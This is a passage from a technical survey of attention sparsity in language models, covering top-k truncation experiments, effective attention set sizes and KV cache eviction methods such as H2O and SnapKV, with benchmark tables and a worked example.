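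The effect of removing several tokens is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. With renormalisation, removing B and C together changes the output by 0.67, although the separate changes are 0 and 0.50. *DropKV* (2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of removing a whole set, and this formula must include the total weight removed. Choosing the best set of k tokens would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, so practical methods score tokens one by one or build the set step by step.

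Goel and colleagues added their score, which takes account of values, to three cache eviction methods that had used only attention weights. This improved accuracy on a set of long-text tasks, by over 30% for H2O.

Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, ignored attention weights altogether and ranked tokens by how far their value vectors were from the average of all cached value vectors. The renormalisation formula gives this ranking if every token has equal weight. They tested it on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, with 8,192 tokens of context and room for 2,048 in the cache. GPT-OSS-20B retained 91% of its full-cache score with this ranking, 50% when tokens were ranked by value-vector length alone, and 76% with a fast version of the CAOTE score, which also uses attention weights. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 88%, 53% and 79%. On a second benchmark, length alone did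 about as well as distance for several models.

These results are weak evidence against using attention weights to measure what a head is doing now. Eviction is permanent, so the methods had to predict which tokens would matter for later queries, and the weights from current queries predicted that poorly. A test with an oracle selector doesn't require this prediction.

### From the head's output to the prediction

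Both formulas cover only the output of one head. A learned matrix called the output projection transforms that output before it reaches the rest of the model, and may shrink errors in some directions and enlarge them in others. The model then adds the results from all heads in the layer, so errors from different heads can cancel or reinforce one another.

Later layers also respond to some directions more than others, so an error of length 0.4 may have no effect, while a much smaller error in another direction may change the answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output measures how fast the loss changes with each entry of that output. Its dot product with the error gives a first estimate of the resulting change in loss.

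Mudarisov and colleagues used the size of this dot product to predict how many tokens a model needs. They fitted a threshold on three models and tested it on a fourth. The prediction was off by a factor of about 1.7 on average, compared with about 3.4 for a prediction based on k alone. The comparison was exploratory and used only four models, with 20 texts for each.

Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, show how much each step from the attention weights to the model's prediction helps in estimating the damage from evicting tokens. They evicted many different sets of tokens from LLaMA-3.1-8B, measured the change in its next-token probabilities, and used rank correlation to check how well four scores ordered the sets by that change. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

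| Score for the evicted set | Rank correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| Attention weight removed | 0.45 |
| Change in attention output (CAOTE) | 0.53 |
| Estimated change in next-token probabilities, one token at a time | 0.67 |
| Estimated change in next-token probabilities, whole set at once | 0.77 |

The change in probabilities is estimated by applying the renormalisation formula to every head, passing the errors through the output projections, adding them over heads and layers, and converting the total into a change in the final score of each possible next token. The amount of weight removed predicts the damage moderately well. Using the value vectors to calculate the error in the attention output improves the estimate only slightly, but following that error through to the model's prediction improves it much more.

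Even the best of these estimates leaves out the effect on later layers. Dropping the tail of a head in the first layer changes the vectors of many tokens. The second layer then computes different queries, keys and values from them, so its attention weights change too, and top-k truncation may keep different tokens. Errors can grow or shrink from layer to layer. Yang and Li list as an open problem a theorem that would track errors from single heads through a whole transformer block.

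Some evidence suggests that smaller errors in head outputs lead to smaller errors in the final layer. *CriticalKV* (2025) describes a selection method that aims to limit the change in head outputs. On 200 news texts, with a fifth of the cache kept, the method reduced the average change in 92% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Mistral-7B. The change at the final layer was also smaller. The measurement covered only the first generated token, so it doesn't show how errors build up over a long answer.

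Sensitivity also varies widely between layers. Mudarisov and colleagues applied deletion to one layer at a time. Keeping 128 tokens per query in the first layer of Gemma-7B raised the model's loss by 70.9%. Applying deletion to just one head in that layer raised the loss by 62.1% on a smaller set of texts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deletion in any one layer raised the loss by at most 1.86%, even with only 16 tokens kept. When truncation makes a whole model fail, the failure may therefore come from very few heads.

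### What to log during the test

It is best to truncate one head at a time before the whole model, because the formulas then predict the first change exactly. Adding t m_T back to the deleted output should restore the original up to rounding error, so any larger difference means the code has a bug.

Besides the weights and coverage, the log should contain:

- the lengths of m_S and m_T and the angle between them, which together with t determine the size of both errors;
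- each error as a share of the length of the full output, for several values of k;
- the ratio C, to show whether a small deletion error comes from cancellation;
- the error after the output projection, for each head and for the sum over the layer's heads;
- the dot product of the error with the gradient, recorded by size for each query so that positive and negative values do not cancel in the average;
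- the tail mass and the kept tokens in both the original and the truncated run, since the two can differ after the first truncated layer;
- the change in each layer's token vectors, in the next-token probabilities and in the loss.

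## Top-k truncation of trained models

Researchers test how much of the tail a trained model uses by removing it from every head at once and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They do not retrain the model, so it cannot adapt to the change.

### The protocol

At every layer, head and query, the code computes the exact attention weights, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It then either leaves the kept weights as they were (deletion) or rescales them to sum to one (renormalisation). The usual measure of damage is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one token this is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and the test records its relative rise:

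(NLL after truncation − original NLL) / original NLL

The effective attention set size is the smallest k that keeps this rise within a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 5% is fairly loose. If the original loss is 3, it allows the loss to rise by 0.15, which lowers the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities by about 14%. At the same original loss, tolerances of 1% and 10% allow falls of about 3% and 26%.

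Mudarisov and colleagues use one k for the whole model, but each head selects its own tokens for each query. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so with k = 16 it makes 1,024 separate selections of 16 tokens for every query. Together, these selections can include more than 16 different tokens and may cover the whole text.

The code has to rank the tokens again in every layer, because truncation in earlier layers changes the weights. Queries near the start of the text, with k or fewer visible tokens, keep all of them. The loss can rise slightly as k grows, so several values near the threshold are worth testing. In one run of Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping 45 tokens met the 5% tolerance, keeping 46 did not, and every tested size from 47 up did.

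The test also needs a control that keeps k random tokens, since a model might do equally well with any k tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues found that random selection did far more damage than selection by weight. But this control is weaker than it looks, because choosing 16 of 1,000 tokens at random keeps the first token less than 2% of the time, and so nearly always removes the attention sink. It also keeps very little of the total weight, so deletion shrinks the head's output to almost nothing. A stricter control would always keep the sink, pick the other tokens at random and renormalise.

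An average loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. If one token in 50 depends on distant text, and truncation raises the loss on those tokens by 1.5, the average loss rises by only 0.03, a 1% increase if it was 3 before.

### Early results on BERT

The first tests of this kind used BERT and related models on short texts. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (Ji, Jain and colleagues, 2021) set every attention weight below a threshold to zero. Removing about 80% of the weights this way lowered scores on question answering, sentiment analysis and predicting masked words by only 0.1 to 1.3%.

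The 80% is a share of the number of weights, not of their sum. A threshold of 0.001 removed about this many. In a text of 400 tokens, 320 weights below that threshold add up to less than 0.32, and often to far less, so the result mostly concerns tails whose total weight was already small. A fixed threshold also fails on longer texts. If a head spread its weight evenly over 2,000 tokens, each would get 0.0005, and the rule would delete them all.

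Gupta, Dar and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention*, fixed the number of tokens instead. They took a BERT model already trained to answer questions about short passages and kept 16 tokens per query, about 4% of the input. They applied softmax only to the kept scores, which renormalised the weights. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 86.9% to 86.2%. They also ran a much larger test without retraining, on a model with 11 billion parameters and 12 sets of questions, but it truncated the feed-forward layers and left attention unchanged, so it is not evidence about the attention tail.

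Except for masked-word prediction, these tasks asked for a label or a short span of the passage. Current models write long answers, and some read prompts of a million tokens. Newer evaluations therefore measure the loss on every token of ordinary text, or test generation from very long prompts.

### Nine models at 1,024 tokens

Mudarisov and colleagues truncated nine language models on 50 texts each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each text was 1,024 tokens long. Under deletion, the effective attention set sizes were:

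| Model | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | not measured | 12 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 59 |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 206 |

At the 5% tolerance, seven of the nine models needed less than 4% of the text per query. Results on Wikipedia articles were similar, with Llama-2-7B needing 101 tokens and Gemma-7B needing 195.

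Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 1% more than triples the number of tokens required for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. So for most of these models, the tokens ranked from about 15th to 50th make a small but measurable difference. Gemma-7B's loss, by contrast, falls from 10% above the original to 1% above it as the number of tokens kept rises from 206 to 283, and is much higher with fewer tokens.

Under deletion, no model stayed within even the 10% tolerance with only five tokens per query. An explanation that names only the top five tokens for every head would therefore describe a model that predicts text noticeably worse than the real one. It could still be right about many individual heads, because all heads share one k, which must be large enough for the most sensitive ones.

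Neither size nor model family predicts how many tokens a model needs. Llama-3.2-1B needs about as many as Llama-3-8B, while Gemma-7B needs 19 times as many as Gemma-2-9B. Mistral-Small-24B needs more than twice as many as Mistral-7B, though the researchers ran the larger model with its parameters compressed to 8 bits, which may have affected the result.

### Longer texts

In a second experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues varied the amount of earlier text from 256 to 2,048 tokens and scored the same final 128 tokens each time. On OpenWebText, with deletion and a 5% tolerance, they found:

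| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 | 5.7 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 | 4.9 times |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 | 6.6 times |

Across these three models and both collections of text, the requirement grew 4.1 to 6.6 times as the text grew eightfold. The numbers at 1,024 tokens are higher than in the first experiment (280 versus 226 for Gemma-7B) because every scored token now has a long text before it, whereas the first experiment also averaged over early tokens, which lose little or nothing.

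The kept share of the text shrinks at this tolerance, but this doesn't imply that the number of tokens needed will level off. On Wikipedia articles, the set sizes for Llama-3-8B were 10, 18, 34 and 66, which is exactly 2 + n/32 for a text of n tokens. If that pattern continued, the model would need about 4,100 tokens at a length of 131,072. Measurements at four short lengths can't support that forecast, but they are compatible with growth in proportion to the text. At the 1% tolerance, the set size for the same model rose from 24 to 241 tokens, growing faster than the text.

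One likely reason for the growth is that longer texts contain more useful information. The untruncated models' loss fell by about 0.3 as the text grew, so they were using the additional tokens. The lower loss also means that a relative tolerance allows a smaller absolute rise, but this explains little of the growth. With the same absolute rise allowed at every length, Llama-3-8B still went from 10 tokens to 54 and Gemma-7B from 76 to 496.

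### Gemma-7B: lost weight or lost content?

Renormalisation cuts the number of tokens Gemma-7B needs from 226 to 7 at the 5% tolerance, and from 206 to 4 at 10%. The number falls from 33 to 15 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 14 to 8 for Mistral-7B. Both versions rank tokens by attention weight, so the main difference is whether the remaining weights are renormalised.

Much of the damage from deletion in Gemma-7B may come from head 12 in the first layer. Truncating that head alone raised the loss by about 62%, even with 128 tokens kept. In Mistral-7B, truncating any single tested layer to 8 tokens raised the loss by at most 0.33%.

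This pattern could arise in a head whose value vectors are nearly identical, as in the extreme case described earlier. If the head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, keeping 128 of them without rescaling shrinks the output vector to about an eighth of its usual length. Rescaling the remaining weights restores the length, even with only 7 tokens. Such a head depends on the total weight of its tail but not on the contents of individual tail tokens.

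The fact that seven tokens are enough does suggest that the tail adds little that the predictions need. If the 1,000 value vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the average of seven would be about 12 times as long as the average of all 1,000 and would point in a different direction. If a model still predicts well after this replacement, its value vectors probably have a large shared part, or its later layers are insensitive to the differences between them.

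But the experiments do not show which of these is true of head 12, because they renormalised all heads together and errors in one head may have offset errors in another. Renormalising head 12 alone would test the mechanism directly, as would comparing the average value vector of its kept tokens with that of its tail tokens.

Truncation may also remove content that matters to only a few predictions, even if it raises the loss by no more than 5%. The diffuse heads that Gibson found in GPT-2 small, for example, help a neuron distinguish Commonwealth from American spelling. Losing that signal could worsen the predictions of a few words in a long text and hardly change the average loss.

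Renormalisation does not always help. When the researchers ranked Mistral-7B's tokens by the length of their weighted value vectors, renormalising raised the number of tokens needed to meet the 10% tolerance from 9 to 11. Where it does help, it shows only that a modified head can do without the tail. The original head gives its top tokens less weight than the modified head does, so an explanation of the original has to account for the remainder, even if only as a nearly constant background.

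### A fixed fact in a growing text

A model may need more tokens because there are more useful ones or because the useful ones face more competition. BABILong, a test that hides short stories in unrelated text, can help separate these explanations, which ordinary text cannot do. In the version Mudarisov and colleagues used, one sentence in the story supports the answer, which is one of six places, such as the kitchen or the garden. They kept the same 100 questions and supporting facts while increasing the background text from zero to about 4,000 tokens.

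The table gives the number of tokens that each model needed under deletion to keep the average loss on the answer within 0.10 of the original:

| Model | No background | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 128 | 256 | 316 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 64 | 256 | over 256 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 760 |

"Over 256" means that no tested size up to 256 was enough.

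Between the shortest and longest texts, the average number of other tokens ranked above each token of the supporting fact rose 50-fold, and the fact's total attention weight fell by more than half. Heads became better at ranking a supporting token above any single other token. In Llama-3-8B, the chance that a given other token ranked at least as high as a supporting token fell from 0.44 to 0.17, but there were about 110 times as many other tokens.

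Mudarisov and colleagues describe this effect with a simple model. If an answer requires K tokens, the text has L tokens, and each of the others has a probability p of outranking the weakest required token, the expected number of tokens to keep is

K + (L − K)p

With 5 required tokens, 4,000 competitors and p = 0.02, the requirement is 85 tokens. It can therefore grow as the text gets longer, even though the model still needs only five.

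Competition does not explain all of the growth. The supporting fact fell about as far down the ranking in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Gemma-7B, yet Qwen-2.5-7B's token requirement doubled while Gemma-7B's rose 12-fold. With renormalisation, Gemma-7B needed 32 tokens both without background and with 4,000 tokens of it, and Qwen-2.5-7B needed 16 in both cases. Lost attention weight is therefore the more likely cause of most of Gemma-7B's increase. The result is less clear at a looser tolerance of 0.20, where Gemma-7B's requirement rose from 8 tokens to 32.

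The rankings are also averages over all heads, most of which may have no role in finding the fact. A model can answer correctly if the fact still ranks highly in a few heads.

As a further control, the researchers kept only the first token and the most recent ones, whatever their weights. With 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of background, none of the tested sizes up to 256 tokens was enough for Qwen-2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. When they chose tokens by weight instead, Qwen-2.5-7B needed only 32 tokens with the shorter background and 64 with the longer one. The first token and recent text evidently can't replace the tokens with the highest attention weights.

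All of these figures are relative to the untruncated models, which often answered wrongly. They chose the right place 63 to 71% of the time without background, and 4,000 tokens of background lowered this by 10 to 23 percentage points. A small set size at the longest length may only mean that the untruncated models had less accuracy to lose.

### Exact top-k decoding

Calculating and ranking every attention weight for a 128,000-token prompt takes a lot of compute. Many long-context tests therefore process the prompt with full attention and truncate only while the model generates the answer. This method is called top-k decoding, and it is exact if the selector uses the true attention scores.

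In *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested exact top-k decoding on models including Llama-3-8B-ProLong and Qwen3-32B. They used tasks from HELMET and LongBench v2, two long-text benchmarks, and three sets of mathematics problems. Performance matched or exceeded that of full attention even when each query attended to only a small share of the tokens.

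The same study also tested how accurate the selection has to be. With 128,000 tokens of context, it kept 2,048 tokens per head and replaced some of the true top tokens with others. Scores improved as the share of true top tokens increased but stopped improving before it reached 100%, so even some of the top 2,048 tokens were unnecessary on these tasks.

Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, give scores for a Llama-3-8B model on the RULER tasks:

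| Prompt tokens kept per query | 8,192-token context | 32,768-token context | 131,072-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 61.3 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

At 32,768 tokens, keeping eight worked as well as keeping all of them. Scores at the longest length are erratic, though. Keeping 128 tokens scored nine points higher than keeping 2,048, so small differences in that column mean little. In a test with a million tokens, keeping one token per query was enough to find one hidden fact.

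### What the prompt has already stored

These results are weaker evidence about the tail than they appear, because the model has already used the tail to process the prompt. Each layer adds its attention output, including the tail's contribution, to a prompt token's vector, and the next layer computes the token's keys and values from that vector and stores them in the KV cache. A later query that attends to only one cached token may therefore still receive information from hundreds of low-weight tokens. For instance, the last word of a paragraph might hold a summary that a diffuse head collected from the whole paragraph.

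This explains how attending to one token can be enough in a text of a million tokens. It also means the test truncates attention for very few queries. If a model reads 128,000 tokens and writes a 100-token answer, more than 99.9% of its queries use full attention. The model normally predicts the first token of the answer at the last position of the prompt, so truncation may have no effect on a one-token answer.

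Mathematics problems are a better test in this respect because the prompt is short and the model generates most of the text. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares several selection methods on LongBench, where prompts are long and answers short, and on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Each method kept 10% of the tokens. The LongBench scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the AIME scores are for a reasoning model based on it.

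| Method | Attention while reading the prompt | LongBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | full | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Quest | full | 44.4 | 7.5 |
| LessIsMore | full | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| OmniKV | full | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| Kascade | truncated | 45.0 | 47.9 |

Quest lost 1.5 points on LongBench and 43 on AIME, so a good score on a task with a long prompt and a short answer is a poor guide to performance when truncation affects most of the text. But the AIME losses come mainly from how the methods select tokens. Kascade, which finds the top tokens in a few layers and reuses them in nearby ones, lost only 2.5 points on AIME, or 6 answers out of 240, with the same number of tokens. So 10% of the tokens seem to be nearly enough for these problems. The model's solutions were 29% longer with Kascade, though, and the extra steps may have made up for some of the damage.

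Changing how a model reads the prompt can matter far more than changing how it generates the answer. In *Δ Attention*, Willette, Lee and Hwang (2025) reversed the usual arrangement. Their model read a 131,000-token prompt through a window of 2,048 recent tokens plus the first few, then generated its answer with full attention. It had to look up one of many random identifiers. Each identifier and its key fitted easily inside the window, but accuracy was 0%, compared with 62% when the model read the prompt normally.

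According to Willette and colleagues, the window changed the output of each layer, so later queries no longer matched the stored keys. They computed full attention for a small fraction of the prompt's queries, measured how much the windowed output differed, and corrected the output for neighbouring queries by the same amount. This raised accuracy to 44%. The result shows that the cache depends heavily on how the model processed the prompt. It doesn't show that losing low-weight tokens caused the errors, because a window also discards distant tokens with large weights.

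*FlashPrefill V2* (2026) comes closer to testing the low-weight tail. Its method skips blocks of prompt tokens that each hold a small share of the attention weight, and adds an estimate of what they would have contributed. Leaving out that estimate lowered scores by up to 6.2 points with 128,000 tokens of context. Low-weight tokens can evidently affect a model's answers through the cache, even if the model could ignore them while generating its answer.

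To avoid the confound, an experiment must also truncate attention while the model processes the prompt. Mudarisov and colleagues did this on short texts, and Deshmukh and colleagues did it on longer ones with a method called Kascade. Kascade lowered the average LongBench score by 0.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.3 points on questions about several documents.

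Kascade also kept full attention in the first layer. In almost all other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 256 tokens held 95% of the attention weight in texts averaging 2,300 tokens, but attention in the first layer was much flatter. With full attention in that layer, an oracle selector matched the fully dense model on one set of questions while keeping between 2.5% and 5% of the tokens. Synk and colleagues also found the flattest attention in the first layer, yet they improved their RULER scores by giving early layers fewer tokens and later layers more. The results may differ because their model had already processed the prompt with full attention, so most of the first layer's computation was complete.

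## Heavy-hitter caches as a test

Top-k truncation leaves every token in the KV cache for later queries, whereas eviction removes some. The best-known early rule for choosing which tokens to evict is H2O, short for "heavy-hitter oracle" (Zhang, Sheng et al., 2023). It keeps the heavy hitters, the tokens that have received the most total attention weight from the queries so far. Because the weights of later queries aren't yet available, H2O predicts them from earlier ones, so it is not an oracle selector despite its name.

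### A small cache worked by hand

H2O reserves half of the cache for heavy hitters and half for the most recent tokens. Each head chooses its own tokens, in three steps:

1. Compute the new token's attention weights over the cached tokens and itself.
2. Add each weight to the running total of the token that received it.
3. If the cache is over its limit, set the most recent tokens aside and evict the older token with the smallest total.

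Suppose the cache holds four tokens, the rule always keeps the latest two, and the text begins "Pin 7291. Mary went home". The attention weights in this example are invented.

| Query | Pin | 7291 | full stop | Mary | went | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin | 1.00 | | | | | |
| 7291 | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | | |
| full stop | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | | | |
| Mary | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | | |
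| went | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Total after "went" | 3.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| home | 0.30 | evicted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total after "home" | 3.50 | evicted | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

After "went" there are five tokens, one more than the cache holds. The rule keeps "Mary" and "went" because they are recent, and evicts "7291" because it has the smallest total of the other three. After "home" the rule keeps "went" and "home" and evicts "Mary", whose total of 0.70 is below the full stop's 0.80. The softmax for "home" covered only the tokens still in the cache, so eviction renormalises the weights.

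If the text continues with a second "Pin", an induction head would attend to the token that followed the first one. With a full cache, it might have given "7291" a weight of 0.8. But the cache has already evicted "7291", so no later query can raise its total.

### The evidence for heavy hitters

Zhang and colleagues studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They counted an attention weight as zero if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its row, and by that measure over 95% of the weights were zero in almost every layer. They concluded that 5% of the cache would be enough for each step. But the number of large weights doesn't determine how much of the total attention weight they cover.

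They also added up the attention each token received and found that the totals follow a power law, with a few very large totals and many small ones. The totals correlated strongly with how often words occur together in the data. The plots arrange the totals by vocabulary word, so some words may rank high partly because they are common.

When the researchers masked the heavy hitters, accuracy fell drastically. Accuracy evidently depends on these tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also depends on the rest. The experiment may also have measured only the effect of removing attention sinks, which are heavy hitters almost by definition because they receive weight from nearly every query. A cleaner experiment would mask the heavy hitters but keep the sinks, and compare the result with masking the same number of other tokens.

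For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the cache from 4% to 100% of the prompt's length and found accuracy comparable to the full cache at about 20%. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. These are the scores of OPT-30B with a 20% cache:

| Task | Guessing | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Heavy hitters only | Both (H2O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
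| PiQA | 50 | 78.5 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 43.2 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 43.0 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.2 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 69.1 |
| MathQA | 20 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 26.9 |

Keeping only the heavy hitters is not enough, probably because a new token has had no time to build up much total attention. Some tasks needed 30 to 40% of the cache on prompts with zero or one worked example, which were only 100 to 300 tokens long.

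The table is weaker evidence that 80% of the tokens are unnecessary than it looks, because the tasks hardly need most of the prompt. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed all five worked examples and kept the full cache. Scores fell by only 1.2 points on PiQA, 1.5 on Winogrande, 3.4 on OpenBookQA and 5 on COPA, a similar test of common sense. A method could therefore lose every example and still score almost as well as the full cache with them. H2O scored between 0.3 and 9 points higher than the full cache without examples, so it preserved some of their benefit.

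The same comparison suggests why keeping only recent tokens failed. A 20% cache holds about 1.2 of the six items in the prompt, which means the question and a bit of the last example. The model answers well from the question alone, so losing the examples cannot explain why accuracy fell to chance. A more likely cause is that the cache dropped the first token, which acts as an attention sink. If so, much of H2O's lead over this baseline may come from keeping one or two sinks.

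A fairer baseline is StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens as well as the latest ones. Zhang and colleagues compared H2O with it on summarisation and on questions about ten documents, where the answer may be in the middle. StreamingLLM did consistently worse than H2O, so in longer texts, selecting tokens by their total attention keeps useful ones beyond the sinks.

### What a failure can mean

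Top-k truncation drops the tokens with the lowest weights for the current query, so it tests whether a query can do without its own low-weight tokens. Eviction drops the tokens with the lowest total weights from past queries, and one of these may be the token that the next query needs most, like "7291" above. It therefore tests whether past attention predicts which tokens all later queries can do without.

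This forecast can easily be wrong about an instruction in a prompt. If a user asks for a long letter and adds "sign it with my initials", the instruction may get little attention weight until the last line. Long reasoning makes the forecast harder still. A model that writes 20,000 tokens with a cache of 4,096 must evict at least 15,904 of them, and an early step may matter again only at the end. With top-k truncation, each query could choose a different 4,096 tokens from everything written so far.

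Goel and colleagues tested three eviction rules on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B. H2O adds up attention weights, TOVA uses only the weights from the latest query, and SnapKV uses those from a window of recent queries. The model read each prompt in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted tokens after each block, so it had to discard most of a long document before reaching a question at the end. The results show how much depends on forecasting which tokens will matter later.

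| Rule | Average, 2,048 tokens kept | Average, 4,096 tokens kept | TriviaQA, 2,048 kept | Passage retrieval, 2,048 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 16.9 | 26.4 | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| TOVA | 37.5 | 41.5 | 90.7 | 18.0 |
| SnapKV | 39.6 | 45.2 | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| Full cache | 49.2 | 49.2 | 91.6 | 99.5 |

On TriviaQA, scores range from 29.4 to 90.7 with the same amount of memory. H2O's loss there can't be due to the model needing more than 2,048 tokens, because TOVA nearly matches the full cache with that many. In passage retrieval, the model must identify which of many passages fits a summary that comes last. All three rules do badly because they must choose what to keep from the passages before the model reads the summary.

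Eviction failures don't necessarily come from bad forecasts of future attention. Using OPT-30B and a 20% cache, Zhang and colleagues found that attention totals from past queries worked as well as totals that included future queries on six short tasks.

A third possible cause is that the model was never trained to work with missing tokens. In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B with full attention and another with eviction. They then tested both on texts of 256,000 tokens, using a version of H2O with a cache one eighth as large as the text. On a task with one hidden fact, the model trained with full attention scored 31 and the model trained with eviction scored 96. The first model scored 91 when it was tested with full attention. A model trained with eviction can evidently keep the fact in the small cache, so the score of 31 does not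 show that the task needs the evicted tokens.

Some of the damage was to the form of the answer. When tokens were missing, models trained with full attention often failed to stop and added random text to their answers. On four sets of questions, losses were large when the answer had to appear at the start of the output, but the two kinds of training did not differ significantly when it could appear anywhere.

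Eviction can fail because it discards tokens that later queries weight heavily, or because those queries also need many low-weight tokens. An experimenter can distinguish these causes by running the same prompts with the full cache, with eviction, and with exact top-k truncation that keeps as many tokens as eviction does. If truncation succeeds where eviction fails, each query needed few enough tokens to fit the budget, but the eviction rule kept the wrong ones. If both fail, the queries probably need more tokens than the budget allows. All three runs should use the same attention method to process the prompt, because full attention at that stage already uses the low-weight tokens.

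It also helps to store the evicted keys where the model can't use them and compute the weight each later query would have given them. A single evicted token with a weight of 0.8 suggests that H2O wrongly predicted the token would matter little, while 800 tokens with 0.001 each suggest that H2O was right to rank each one low, though the model may still have used them together. These weights are only approximate after the first layer, because eviction changes the queries. Yang and Li's bound on the error for a later query also requires the evicted keys, so it can diagnose a failure but not prevent one.

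### The bias towards old tokens

A running total favours tokens that have been in the cache for a long time. Suppose one token has received an average weight of 0.00001 from 100,000 queries, and another 0.0004 from 2,000 queries. Their totals are 1.0 and 0.8, so H2O evicts the second, even though it gets 40 times as much attention per query.

Seeger and colleagues correct for this by dividing each total by the number of queries that contributed to it. In the worked example, the cache still drops "7291" after "went", because its score is 0.50/4 = 0.125 and the full stop's is 0.70/3 = 0.233. After "home", the full stop has 0.80/4 = 0.200 and "Mary" has 0.70/3 = 0.233, so the cache drops the full stop and keeps "Mary".

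The table compares scores on four sets of questions, with texts of 128,000 tokens and a cache of 32,768 tokens. The first column shows a model trained and run with full attention. The models in the three H2O columns were trained with the same eviction rule in place.

| Questions | Full attention | Plain total | Normalised total | Released H2O code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.5 | 16.3 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
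| TriviaQA | 55.2 | 39.5 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 47.7 | 17.0 | 30.7 | 22.0 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

Normalising raises the score by 18 points on average without adding tokens to the cache. Measuring the loss with the plain total would have greatly overstated what the model needs.

But Zhang and colleagues had tried averaging instead of adding, and their results got worse. Text length may explain the difference, because their 2023 tasks were far shorter and old tokens had less opportunity to accumulate weight. At 64,000 tokens, normalising gained only about 5 points for models trained with eviction, and nothing on average for models trained with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, even the models trained with full attention gained 5 points.

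Age does not fully explain why the plain total fails either, and dividing by age is not the only fix. The code that Zhang and colleagues released sums the totals over all texts the model is processing together and evicts the same positions from each. It does not correct for age, yet it did about as well as the normalised version on three of the four sets.

### Four rules with the same budget

Yang and Li compared four later methods with equal amounts of cache. SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention weights they receive from the end of the prompt. Ada-KV also divides the budget unequally among heads, and PyramidKV divides it among layers, giving more to the early ones. StreamingLLM ignores the weights and keeps the first and latest tokens.

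They used two benchmarks. LongBench-v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, which they cut to 32,000 tokens. RULER mixes tasks that require one fact with tasks that require many. The table below gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores with half the cache. The RULER column is the average score over four lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Method | LongBench-v2 | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 26.8 | 81.6 |
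| SnapKV | 27.0 | 81.2 |
| Ada-KV | 26.6 | 81.8 |
| PyramidKV | 18.1 | 79.9 |
| StreamingLLM | 27.0 | 46.4 |

Discarding the whole middle of a document does not lower a model's score on LongBench-v2, but it lowers the score on RULER by 35 points. That drop is far larger than the uncertainty of about 7 points in the full-cache average.

The size of that loss makes sense, because a rule that keeps half the text by position will keep a randomly placed fact about half the time. StreamingLLM retained 57% of the full score. Seeger and colleagues found an even closer match with one eighth of the cache. When the cache kept only the opening and latest tokens, the model retrieved the hidden fact 13% of the time, and training with the rule in place did not help.

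StreamingLLM's lower score on RULER is poor evidence that models need low-weight tokens, because StreamingLLM also drops tokens with large weights. SnapKV and Ada-KV kept the same number of tokens but chose them by attention weight, and their scores barely fell.

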